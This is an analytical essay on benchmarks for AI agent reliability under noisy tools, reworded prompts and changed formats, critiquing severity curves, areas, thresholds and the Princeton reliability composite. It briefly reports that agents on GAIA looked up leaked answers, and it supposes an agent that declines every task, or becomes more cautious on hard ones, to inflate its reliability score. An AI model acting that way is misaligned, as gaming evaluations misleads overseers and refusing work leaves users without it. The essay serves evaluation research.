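Comparing a model before and after training gives a cleaner test than comparing models from different companies. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained two Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. One version practiced only in clean environments, using a standard method called GSPO. The other used the same method, but up to half of its practice runs had noisy users or tools, and the noise got harder as the model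 learned to cope. These are the averages over τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom tasks, with the noisy scores from AgentNoiseBench:

| Model | Training | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 28.3% | 22.7% |
| | Clean practice | 41.0% | 32.9% |
| | Clean and noisy practice | 42.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 38.7% | 29.7% |
| | Clean practice | 49.6% | 38.7% |
| | Clean and noisy practice | 51.7% | 44.2% |

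Practice without noise raised the smaller model's clean score by 12.7 points and its noisy score by 10.2. The accuracy gain carried over to noisy conditions, though slightly less than a slope of 0.90 would have predicted. Adding noise to the practice raised the clean score by another 1.8 points and the noisy score by another 4.7. Better accuracy explains less than 2 of those 4.7 points. Adding noise had a similar effect on the larger model, raising its clean score by 2.1 points and its noisy score by 5.5.

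So a robustness gain can be more than an accuracy gain. It is less clear whether the gain extends to unfamiliar noise, because the training covered most of the test's categories, including vague and inconsistent users, failing tools, and incomplete or misleading data. The paper by Chen and colleagues also shares several authors with AgentNoiseBench. In the image research, models that had learned to handle artificial corruptions showed little extra robustness to new photographs. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness to new photographs had a correlation of only 0.24. A test on faults that the training didn't include, ideally recorded from real systems, would show whether agents have the same problem.

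### Will capable agents be robust anyway?

The high correlations lend some support to the objection that reliability is redundant with capability. If clean accuracy predicts 84% of the variation in noisy scores, developers could work only on accuracy and expect most of the robustness to follow. Rabanser and colleagues grant the objection only at 100% accuracy. They compare it to the argument that fairness needs no separate measurement once accuracy is perfect, because a classifier that never makes a mistake treats every group equally well.

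Perfect clean accuracy guarantees consistency but not robustness, because an agent that scores perfectly with working tools may still fail when they break. Rabanser and colleagues similarly note that an accurate model can degrade sharply under small changes to its input. Extending the τ²-bench line to 100% clean accuracy would give a noisy score of about 75%. That figure isn't a forecast, since no agent in the data comes near 100%, but nothing in the data suggests that higher clean accuracy alone would close the gap.

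The objection also fails when people choose between agents, because agents with similar clean accuracy can perform differently with noisy tools. Eight of the 25 rows have clean scores between 69% and 75%, and their scores with tool noise range from 46% to 57%. o3 and GLM-4.5 with thinking both have a clean score of 70%, but o3 completes 8 more tasks in every 100 than GLM-4.5 when the tools are noisy.

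The objection is more convincing as a warning about claims of progress. When a developer calls a new model "more robust" because its noisy score went up, the model may only be more accurate. The clean scores of that model and several others tested under the same noise are enough to check this.

That check gets harder as clean scores approach 100%, because the agents bunch together at one end of the plot, where small errors can change the line a lot. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, going from 97% to 99% means solving two more tasks, but on the logit scale that step is as large as going from 50% to 75%. The perturbed scores can also hit a ceiling. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail with a probability of 20%, most of their 15 models kept nearly all of their clean success rate, which leaves few differences to explain. Harsher faults would spread the agents out again.

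## ReliabilityBench: area under a severity curve

A single fault rate can be too low to separate strong agents, or so high that nearly all agents fail. Testing at several rates avoids guessing the right one. A *severity curve* plots the success rate against the strength of one perturbation, and the area under it summarizes the curve as a single number. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) extends the curve to a surface by varying the number of trials, the strength of rewording and the rate of tool faults.

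### ImageNet-C: five levels of fog

The idea comes from image classification. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's photographs, including fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity.

If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

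$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) sums a model's errors across severity levels for each corruption, divides that sum by the same sum for AlexNet, an early neural network, and averages the results over all 15 corruptions. If the levels are equally spaced, each sum is in effect the area under a curve of error against severity. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts the corruptions on a common scale, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does.

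A second measure counts only the errors that the corruption added:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of clean photos wrong and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% wrong at five increasing levels of fog, which sum to 350. A newer network gets 20% of clean photos wrong and 30, 45, 60, 70 and 80% of foggy ones, which sum to 285. The newer network's corruption error is 285/350, or 81%. But across the five levels, fog added 185 points to its errors and only 150 to AlexNet's, so its relative corruption error is 185/150, or 123%.

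Something similar happened with a real network, ResNet-50, which had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Relative mCE, like any measure of absolute drop, favors weak models, and AlexNet got only 56.5% of clean photos right, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, because ResNeXt-50 was only one point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photos yet had a relative mCE of 88.6%.

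### From a curve to a surface

Gupta defines the reliability surface $R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)$ as the probability that an agent succeeds on all $k$ trials of a task (pass^k) when the task is reworded with strength $\varepsilon$ and tools fail at intensity $\lambda$. Both $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ run from 0 to 1. In the experiments, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 meant synonyms, new date formats and reordered constraints, and 0.2 added distracting details, corrections and full paraphrases. At a $\lambda$ of 0.2, between 15% and 20% of tool calls failed.

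The paper proposes three summaries of the surface. One is its volume:

$$\text{Volume}=\int_{1}^{K}\!\left(\int_{0}^{1}\!\int_{0}^{1} R(k,\varepsilon,\lambda)\,d\lambda\,d\varepsilon\right)dk$$

Here $K$ is the largest number of trials. A perfect agent has a volume of $K-1$, so volumes are comparable only if $K$ is the same. The second summary, the gradient, measures how steeply success falls in each direction. The third is the critical threshold, the point at which $R$ drops below an acceptable level. With three variables, these points usually form a boundary, since an agent might fall below 80% with many tool faults and no rewording, or with fewer faults and heavy rewording. A single threshold exists only if the tester holds two of the variables fixed.

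Gupta compared two agent designs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Reflexion also reflects on its failures and revises its approach. ReAct had a volume of 0.900 and Reflexion 0.875, and Gupta concluded that simpler designs hold up better under stress.

### What the volume rests on

Those volumes are based on little data. Each design ran 240 episodes, attempting 20 tasks twice at every combination of three rewording levels (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and two tool-fault levels (0 and 0.2).

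The formula integrates over $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ up to 1, but the measurements stop at 0.2, so they cover only 4% of the square. If success never rises as conditions get harder and averages 0.900 over the tested region, the true volume could be anywhere from about 0.04 to about 0.9. The published number must therefore be some average over the tested conditions, but the paper doesn't explain how Gupta calculated it.

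If the volume is a plain average, the gap of 0.025 between the designs is six of 240 episodes, with a standard error of about 0.029 even if 12 runs of the same task are treated as independent. The volumes may instead count pairs of trials in which both succeeded, since they average 0.888, below the overall success rate of 91.04% for both designs. The paper labels the 91.04% pass^2, but it equals 437 of 480 episodes, and no whole number of pairs out of 240 gives it. Counted in pairs, ReAct's lead is three out of 120. Chance could easily explain the lead under either reading.

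The gradient is also reported in the wrong units. Between the two fault levels, ReAct lost 7.5 points and Reflexion lost 10.0. Gupta gives the slopes as −0.38 and −0.50 per 0.1 of $\lambda$, but they must be per whole unit, because a loss of 0.50 per 0.1 would take an agent from 100% to zero by $\lambda$ = 0.2. Two fault levels are also too few to show whether success falls steadily or collapses at some point.

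Recovery rates are more direct evidence for ReAct. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67%). The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so Gupta's conclusion is plausible but not established.

A larger experiment would still need a better fault scale, because raising $\lambda$ changes the kind of fault as well as the number. The mildest profile has timeouts, delays and empty replies. The next adds rate limits, outdated data and changed formats. The harshest, which Gupta defined but did not run, includes account suspensions that no retry can fix. If success fell as $\lambda$ rose, nobody could tell whether more faults or worse faults were responsible.

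### Two agents with the same area

Suppose agents C and D attempt the same tasks with tools that fail at five equally spaced rates:

| Share of tool calls that fail | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 75% |
| 10% | 80% | 73% |
| 20% | 70% | 70% |
| 30% | 60% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% | 65% |

The trapezoidal rule joins neighboring points with straight lines and adds up the area underneath. Dividing by the width of the tested range gives a normalized area:

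$$A=\frac{1}{s_m-s_1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}(s_{j+1}-s_j)\,\frac{p_j+p_{j+1}}{2}$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the severities and $p_j$ is the success rate at severity $s_j$. Both agents have a normalized area of 70%, but C is much better when tools usually work and D is much better when they often fail.

The area is the expected success rate if every fault rate between 0% and 40% is equally likely, which is a strange assumption for most companies. Suppose a company finds from its logs that 80% of days have no faults, and that 10, 5, 3 and 2% of days have fault rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40% respectively. With those weights, C completes 86% of tasks and D completes 74%. D's 15-point advantage on the worst days makes little difference because those days are rare.

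Some papers also divide by the clean score. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that control simulated robots from camera images while an attacker alters the images. C then scores 70/90, or 0.78, and D scores 70/75, or 0.93, so D is clearly ahead instead of tied. Like the retention ratio, this measure favors agents with a low clean score.

### Changing the range or the spacing

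The tie between C and D also depends on where the tester starts and stops:

| Fault rates tested | Area for C | Area for D |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 80.0% | 72.8% |
| 0% to 40% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 20% to 40% | 60.0% | 67.3% |

The spacing of the fault rates can reverse the order of C and D even when the range stays the same. Suppose a tester takes a plain average of five scores, as ImageNet-C does with errors, but chooses fault rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40%. Linear interpolation between the tested points to fill in missing scores gives an average of 75.0% for C and 71.4% for D. With rates of 0, 20, 30, 35 and 40%, the averages are 65.0% for C and 68.6% for D.

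The trapezoidal rule largely corrects for uneven spacing because it gives wide gaps more weight, but it needs a severity scale with a real unit, such as a fault rate. Rewording has no such unit, and Gupta's formal definition gives paraphrases an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 while the experiments use 0.2. The robot benchmark *LIBERO-MOR* has a usable scale for motion blur, which it sets at 5, 9 and 15 pixels. Its levels for missing readings of the robot's own position don't form a single scale, because the mildest drops 10% of readings and repeats the previous value, while the other two drop 50% and 100% and substitute zeros.

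Averages over a grid of task difficulties depend on the chosen levels in the same way. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) has agents fill gaps in a schedule, with six levels for the number of gaps and nine for the number of misleading options. Neither set of levels is evenly spaced, and a model's overall score is the plain average over all 54 combinations. The paper also includes a heatmap for each model, so readers can check any part of the grid or weight it differently.

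### OccuBench: more faults and longer ones

*OccuBench* has a less ambitious severity test with far more tasks per condition. The researchers varied the number of faults per run from the usual two, while keeping each fault's length at two tool calls and using a mixture of visible and silent faults. These are the results for two models, with the clean and two-fault scores taken from the main results:

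| Faults per run | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 3.5 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.5% | 69.9% |
| 1 | 71.5% | 61.3% |
| 2 | 63.9% | 54.2% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 49.7% |

The normalized areas are 66% for Opus and 57% for Qwen. Opus is ahead at every level, so any weighting of these levels would put it first. The area doesn't show that most of this lead appears with the first fault. The models are less than two points apart on clean tasks and about ten points apart with a single fault, and the gap hardly changes with more faults. A test with only heavy faults would not have shown that Qwen's weakness is in coping with the first fault.

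The researchers also kept the number of faults at two and varied their length. As the length rose from one call to four, Opus fell from 67.8% to 57.9% and Qwen from 59.7% to 49.2%. Two faults of four calls disrupt eight calls in total, as do four faults of two calls. Opus scored 57.9% and 60.2% in these two conditions, and Qwen scored 49.2% and 49.7%. At two disrupted calls, the scores are 67.8% and 71.5% for Opus and 59.7% and 61.3% for Qwen. With 382 tasks per score, none of these differences between the two tests is clearly more than noise. The total number of disrupted calls might therefore work as a single severity scale for both tests. It can also be compared with the length of an average task, which is about 16 calls.

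### Curve, area or threshold

Publishing the whole curve avoids most of these problems. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed this in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* for image classifiers facing deliberate attacks, when papers usually reported accuracy at one attack strength. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that this can be misleading, because for any two separate sets of attack strengths, one can construct two classifiers so that one is more robust throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. As late as 2026, *Adversarial Frontiers* was still arguing that the curve should be the main tool for such evaluations.

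Curves also show what kind of failure a developer has to fix. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the robot model π0.5 kept 67.0% of its clean success rate under mild motion blur, 35.6% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three levels. OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5% of its clean success rate when the instruction contained a single distracting clause, so harsher versions could hardly lower it further.

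A fix can also look much more useful at one severity than at another. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested an agent with and without a program that checks whether each tool call took effect. On a task to activate a customer's account, the agent with the checks succeeded every time at both fault levels. Without them, it succeeded 92% of the time at the low level and 64% at the high one, so the benefit grew from 8 percentage points to 36.

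Curves are hard to rank, however, and a benchmark with 20 agents and ten perturbations would have 200 of them. A slope is one way to condense a curve. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) fits a line to agents' partial-credit scores on tasks of four lengths, from under five minutes of human work to over two hours. But as the paper points out, an agent that fails at every length can have a slope near zero. The line also treats the four lengths as evenly spaced.

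For someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, a more useful number is the highest severity at which success stays above a stated threshold. Khanal and colleagues describe a similar measure from the research group METR, the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. *AEROS* (2026), which presents a control system for robots, applies the idea to faults by raising the chance that any one skill fails from 10% to 90% in nine steps, with 100 trials per task at each step. The system stayed above 90% success until the failure rate reached 80%, while two published alternatives had dropped below 90% success by a failure rate of 50%. Earlier experiments in the paper used failure rates of 30% to 40%, where the system succeeded every time, so they could not show at what rate it breaks down.

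The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of range does for an area. These are the highest tested fault rates at which agents C and D meet three possible requirements:

| Required success rate | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | Never meets it |
| 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 65% | 20% | 40% |

An operator can give a reason for choosing 80% or 65%, such as how many failed tasks the staff can handle. Weighting every fault rate from 0% to 40% equally is much harder to justify.

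Thresholds are also sensitive to noise, especially when the curve is flat. With a required success rate of 60%, Opus tolerates four faults on *OccuBench* and Qwen tolerates one. But Opus's 60.2% is 230 of 382 tasks, and it would have missed the requirement with one fewer. A safer rule requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above the required rate. Under that rule, Opus tolerates one fault and Qwen none.

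## The Princeton reliability profile: one score or twelve

A severity curve covers one perturbation, but someone running an agent also wants to know whether it succeeds consistently, handles reworded prompts and can detect its own failures. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton measure all of these with twelve metrics and average most of the metrics into one reliability score. They released the study in February 2026 and had revised it by June, with newer models and a corrected consistency metric.

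### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The June version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest is Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, and the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. Each model attempted the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had passed the audit for errors. Each also attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. GAIA accepts only an exact match with the right answer.

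The protocol tests the agent under four conditions. The agent runs every original task five times. It also runs five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o writes in the style of a hurried user, and on τ-bench the simulated customer keeps that style throughout the conversation. In a third condition, tool calls fail with a nominal probability of 20%, and in a fourth, field names, dates and response formats change. After each task, the agent rates its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The February version covered 14 models and took 500 passes through the benchmarks, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' announcement of the study.

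The GAIA results from February and June aren't comparable. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that presents the scores, agents could originally open a folder that held the answers, and many went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers closed both routes before the June release. Such leaks can inflate robustness as well as accuracy, because an agent that looks up the answer doesn't depend much on how the question was worded.

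### Twelve metrics, eight of them in the average

All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In this table, $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, $c$ is the agent's stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

| Metric | Definition | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Mean of $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over tasks | 1/9 |
| Trajectory consistency, distribution | 1 minus the difference between runs in the mix of actions | 1/18 |
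| Trajectory consistency, sequence | 1 minus the difference between runs in the order of actions | 1/18 |
| Resource consistency | $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities | 1/9 |
| Brier score | 1 minus the mean of $(c-y)^2$ | 1/3 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate | 0 |
| Discrimination | Chance that a success got a higher confidence than a failure | 0 |
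| Fault robustness | Success rate with failing tools ÷ clean accuracy, at most 1 | 1/9 |
| Environment robustness | The same, with changed formats | 1/9 |
| Prompt robustness | The same, with paraphrases | 1/9 |
| Compliance and harm severity | See "Scoring safe failures apart from harmful ones" | 0 |

The two trajectory metrics give different scores when an agent takes the same actions in a different order. Suppose one run looks up the customer, looks up the order and issues a refund, and another run swaps the two lookups. The mix of actions is identical, so the distribution score is 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the sequence score is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. According to Princeton University's *Methodology*, both metrics compare only successful runs. For resource consistency, a standard deviation equal to 20% of the mean gives a score of 0.82, and one equal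 to 50% gives 0.61.

Calibration and discrimination also measure different things. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no hint of which tasks it got wrong. Its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score penalizes both faults, which is why it alone represents predictability in the overall score:

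$$\mathcal{R}=\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{consistency}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{predictability}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{robustness}}\right)$$

On τ-bench, Princeton University's *GPT-5.5* page lists 0.839 for consistency, 0.844 for predictability and 0.973 for robustness. Their average is 0.885, which the page rounds to 0.89.

### Outcome consistency before and after the correction

The February formula for outcome consistency contained an error that changed what it measured. For each task, it took 1 minus the sample variance of the results divided by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which the researchers described as the largest variance possible at that success rate. But for $K$ pass-or-fail runs, the sample variance is

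$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$$

With five runs, the ratio is therefore 1.25 whenever the runs disagree, whether they split 4–1 or 3–2. The score is then −0.25, which the code clipped to 0. If all five runs agree, the variance is zero and the score is 1. So the average over tasks was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

The published scores confirm this. On an older copy of Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the 26 τ-bench tasks, the outcome consistency scores of all 13 listed agents are multiples of 1/26. The highest, 0.77, corresponds to 20 of 26 tasks. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page lists a score of 0.538, or 14 of 26. The agent with 32.1% accuracy beat the one with 80.8% on this metric by a single task, 18 to 17.

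Four outside readers reported the error. The researchers replaced the formula with $(2\hat p-1)^2$, which gives partial credit for partial agreement. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs agree, 0.36 if four succeed and one fails, and 0.04 if the split is 3–2. Swapping successes and failures doesn't change the score, so an agent that always fails also scores 1.

The new formula also reflects how often two runs of the same task agree. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$, two separate runs have the same result with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives the score, $(2p-1)^2$. A score of 0.8 would mean that two runs agree 90% of the time.

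That reading is exact only with very many runs. With few runs, chance agreement raises the score by $4p(1-p)/K$ on average:

| True success rate on every task | Many runs | Five runs | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 65% (agent B) | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 100%, or 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that flips a coin on every task averages 0.2 over five runs, and this average changes with the number of runs, so scores from different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Readers can remove this bias from a published score $C$ by computing $(KC-1)/(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of runs.

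The revised τ-bench scores seem to come from three runs per task, not the five in the paper. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three on each of 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five on each). Its outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs per task, with all three agreeing on 21 tasks and splitting on five. Corrected for the small number of runs per task, the consistency score is 0.74, which means that two runs of the same task agree about 87% of the time.

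With three runs, every split task scores 1/9, because the only possible splits are 2–1 and 1–2. The new metric then has only two levels, like the old one, and ranks agents exactly as the share of unanimous tasks would. The correction was meant to provide a smoother scale, which requires at least four runs, and preferably many more.

### How accuracy gets into the predictability score

The Brier score depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, $(c-y)^2$ is 0 for each success and 1 for each failure, so the score, which is one minus the average of these values, equals the agent's accuracy. Such an agent will look more predictable if it solves more tasks, even if it learns nothing about its own limits.

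Gemini 3.5 Flash comes close to this on τ-bench. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists its accuracy as 80.8% and its Brier score as 0.82. It would have scored 0.81 if it had always reported complete certainty. Its discrimination is 0.52, so its confidence hardly separates successes from failures, yet its predictability is among the benchmark's better scores. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models' confidence on τ-bench carried no information about which answers were correct.

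Across the 15 agents in the tracker, averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness. Predictability also varies the most, from 0.43 to 0.84, a spread of 0.41, while consistency and robustness each have a spread of 0.15. So although the three dimensions have equal weights, predictability largely determines the agents' ranking.

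GPT-5.5 and the much older Claude 3 Haiku show the effect on τ-bench. The older model's scores are from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page:

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| Consistency | 0.839 | 0.743 |
| Predictability | 0.844 | 0.380 |
| Robustness | 0.973 | 0.979 |
| Overall | 0.89 | 0.70 |

Predictability accounts for 84% of the gap in the overall score. Claude 3 Haiku fails four runs in five but is still slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on robustness, for the same reason that weak models did well on other retention ratios. Its successes fell only under format changes, from 16 in 78 clean runs to the equivalent of 15, a ratio of 0.938. GPT-5.5 went from 62 to the equivalent of 57, a ratio of 0.919.

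### Why failing tools hardly mattered

Fault robustness is close to its maximum for most agents. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, ten of the 15 agents score 1.00, and only one scores below 0.95. The researchers conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the large losses in *Bench2Robust*, and the published fault procedure suggests another explanation for the high scores.

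The procedure selects 20% of tool calls to fail, but the program that injects the fault retries each selected call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent gets an error only if all three retries fail, which happens in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the selected calls. If the experiments followed this procedure, only 2.1% of all tool calls returned an error, and the other selected calls succeeded after a delay of less than half a second. An agent that makes ten calls would then have a 19% chance of getting at least one error. A score near 1 under these conditions is weak evidence of how well the agent would cope if a fifth of its calls failed.

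Capping the ratio at 1 adds to the crowding of scores at the maximum. Suppose changed formats have no effect on an agent, but chance makes its measured ratio either 0.95 or 1.05 with equal probability. Uncapped measurements would average 1, but the cap reduces every 1.05 to 1.00, so half the measurements equal the maximum and the average falls to 0.975. The cap therefore hides how noisy the ratios are and makes an unaffected agent look slightly fragile on average.

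In Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an earlier table of 13 agents, seven agents score 1.00 with faults and nine with changed formats. Those 16 of 26 scores are not far from what we would expect if the perturbations had no effect, once rounding and exact ties are included. Publishing the uncapped ratios would help readers judge the noise without new runs. If several agents scored 5% higher when their tools failed, readers would know not to take a 5% loss seriously.

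Paraphrases did separate the models. Only one of those 13 agents scored 1.00 on them, and the 15 agents on GAIA scored between 0.66 and 1.00. The researchers call it counterintuitive that models tolerate broken infrastructure but do worse when a request is reworded. This is less surprising if only 2% of calls failed. Their explanation for why rewording lowered scores more on GAIA than on τ-bench is more convincing. An airline agent has few tools, so it often makes the same calls even when it slightly misreads a request, whereas on the open web a slight misreading can send the agent on an entirely different search.

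Some of the paraphrases may not be equivalent to the originals. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase names France and Paris, which leaves only the population to look up. Paraphrases like this make a task easier and could hide losses on other paraphrases.

### Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy

The study's main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and much less on GAIA, where, according to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

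Two generations of Google's Gemini Pro, released 11 months apart, show what such an average contains:

| | GAIA: 2.5 Pro | GAIA: 3.1 Pro | τ-bench: 2.5 Pro | τ-bench: 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 52.5% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 82.1% |
| **Overall reliability** | **0.78** | **0.82** | **0.81** | **0.86** |
| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trajectory consistency, sequence | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
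| Resource consistency | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Brier score | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Fault robustness | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

On GAIA, Gemini's accuracy rose by 24 points and its overall reliability by 0.04. This sixfold difference exaggerates the lag in reliability, because the 15 agents on GAIA vary much less in reliability than in accuracy. Their accuracy ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%, and their overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.85. Gemini's gain covers more than a third of the accuracy range and about a quarter of the reliability range, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw gains suggest.

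The composite also depends on accuracy through the Brier score, so some of the progress in "reliability" is progress in accuracy. This strengthens the researchers' conclusion, because if a third of the overall score rises almost automatically as models solve more tasks, and the total still barely rises, the other two thirds can't have improved much.

The individual metrics are more informative than the trend. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, they mostly got worse at telling their successes from their failures. An operator who wants an agent to flag doubtful answers for a person to check needs this ability, which better calibration doesn't provide. Agents also chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and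 colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

A weak model is consistent partly because it consistently fails. On GAIA, the least accurate of the 15 agents, at 12.9%, ties with three others for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. The other three have accuracies from 68.5% to 79.2%.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used two benchmarks with only one scaffold each, and a different scaffold could give a model a qualitatively different profile. They also set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, so agents run at a higher temperature could be less consistent than these scores indicate. Bjarnason and colleagues did not see this effect of temperature in their coding agents, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

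### For and against a single score

Fifteen agents, twelve metrics and two benchmarks make 360 numbers, too many to compare easily. A composite score reduces them to a ranked list. It also lets people track progress over time, as Epoch AI does for general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146 on that index and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155. Developers can also aim for a higher composite without arguing about which of the twelve metrics to improve. The finding that reliability trails accuracy would be hard to state without a single number for reliability.

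The average hides differences that appear in the Gemini table. Between the two versions, outcome consistency on GAIA rose by 0.10, while consistency in the order of actions fell by 0.10. The newer model is a clear improvement for a customer who sees only the answer, but it may be worse for a bank that has to audit each step. Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied trajectories are sometimes desirable and suggest leaving out the action-order metric in those cases, which amounts to using a different composite for each kind of user.

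Averaging also hides which perturbation an agent can't handle. In the earlier τ-bench table, two agents have clean accuracies of 73.8% and 72.3%, and both have a robustness score of 0.93:

| Score | Agent at 73.8% | Agent at 72.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tools | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Changed formats | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| **Robustness** | **0.93** | **0.93** |

A company whose suppliers keep changing their software should avoid the agent on the left, and one that serves the general public should avoid the agent on the right. With 26 tasks, however, either difference could be partly luck. Both companies would conclude that the choice doesn't matter if they looked only at the composite score.

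The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide rare but catastrophic failures. The same argument applies, less strongly, to the measures they included. One agent on GAIA kept only 62% of its clean accuracy when tools failed, by far the worst result in its column, yet its overall reliability is 0.72, the same as that of an agent with a perfect fault score.

Critics also often object to the weights. A public review of the February version on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, argues that the weights should depend on the application and that the paper gives no method for choosing them. In finance, for example, breaking a rule matters far more than a fluctuating bill. The review also questions whether some metrics overlap, which would make the average count the same strength twice. Overlap among the three dimensions is a much smaller problem than their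 overlap with accuracy. In the tracker's current scores, the correlations between dimensions are modest, at 0.42 for consistency and predictability, 0.29 for predictability and robustness, and 0.18 for consistency and robustness.

Arbitrary weights matter less if reasonable alternatives give nearly the same ranking. In AgentPulse, another composite score for agents, no agent moved more than one rank when a single weight changed. Princeton's composite is fairly stable too. If any one of its three dimensions counts twice as much as each of the others, none of the 15 agents moves more than about two places, and the same three stay on top. A critic who wants somewhat more emphasis on consistency would therefore get nearly the same ranking.

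The order barely changes when the weights are adjusted, but that doesn't show that the composite measures the right thing. The order is stable partly because predictability varies so much more than the other dimensions that it still has a large influence at half their weight. Rescaling each dimension to the same spread before averaging would be a more demanding test than adjusting the weights. Leaving dimensions out changes the order more. On robustness alone, the seventh-place agent, which has an accuracy of 50.3%, would come first.

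A composite that leaves out accuracy is also a risky target for developers. An agent that declines every task and reports 0% confidence in having completed it would get a perfect score for outcome consistency and a perfect Brier score. Its robustness would be undefined, since its clean accuracy is zero. More realistically, an agent that became more cautious on hard tasks could raise its reliability score while completing less work. A reliability composite should therefore always appear next to clean accuracy, as it does in the tracker.

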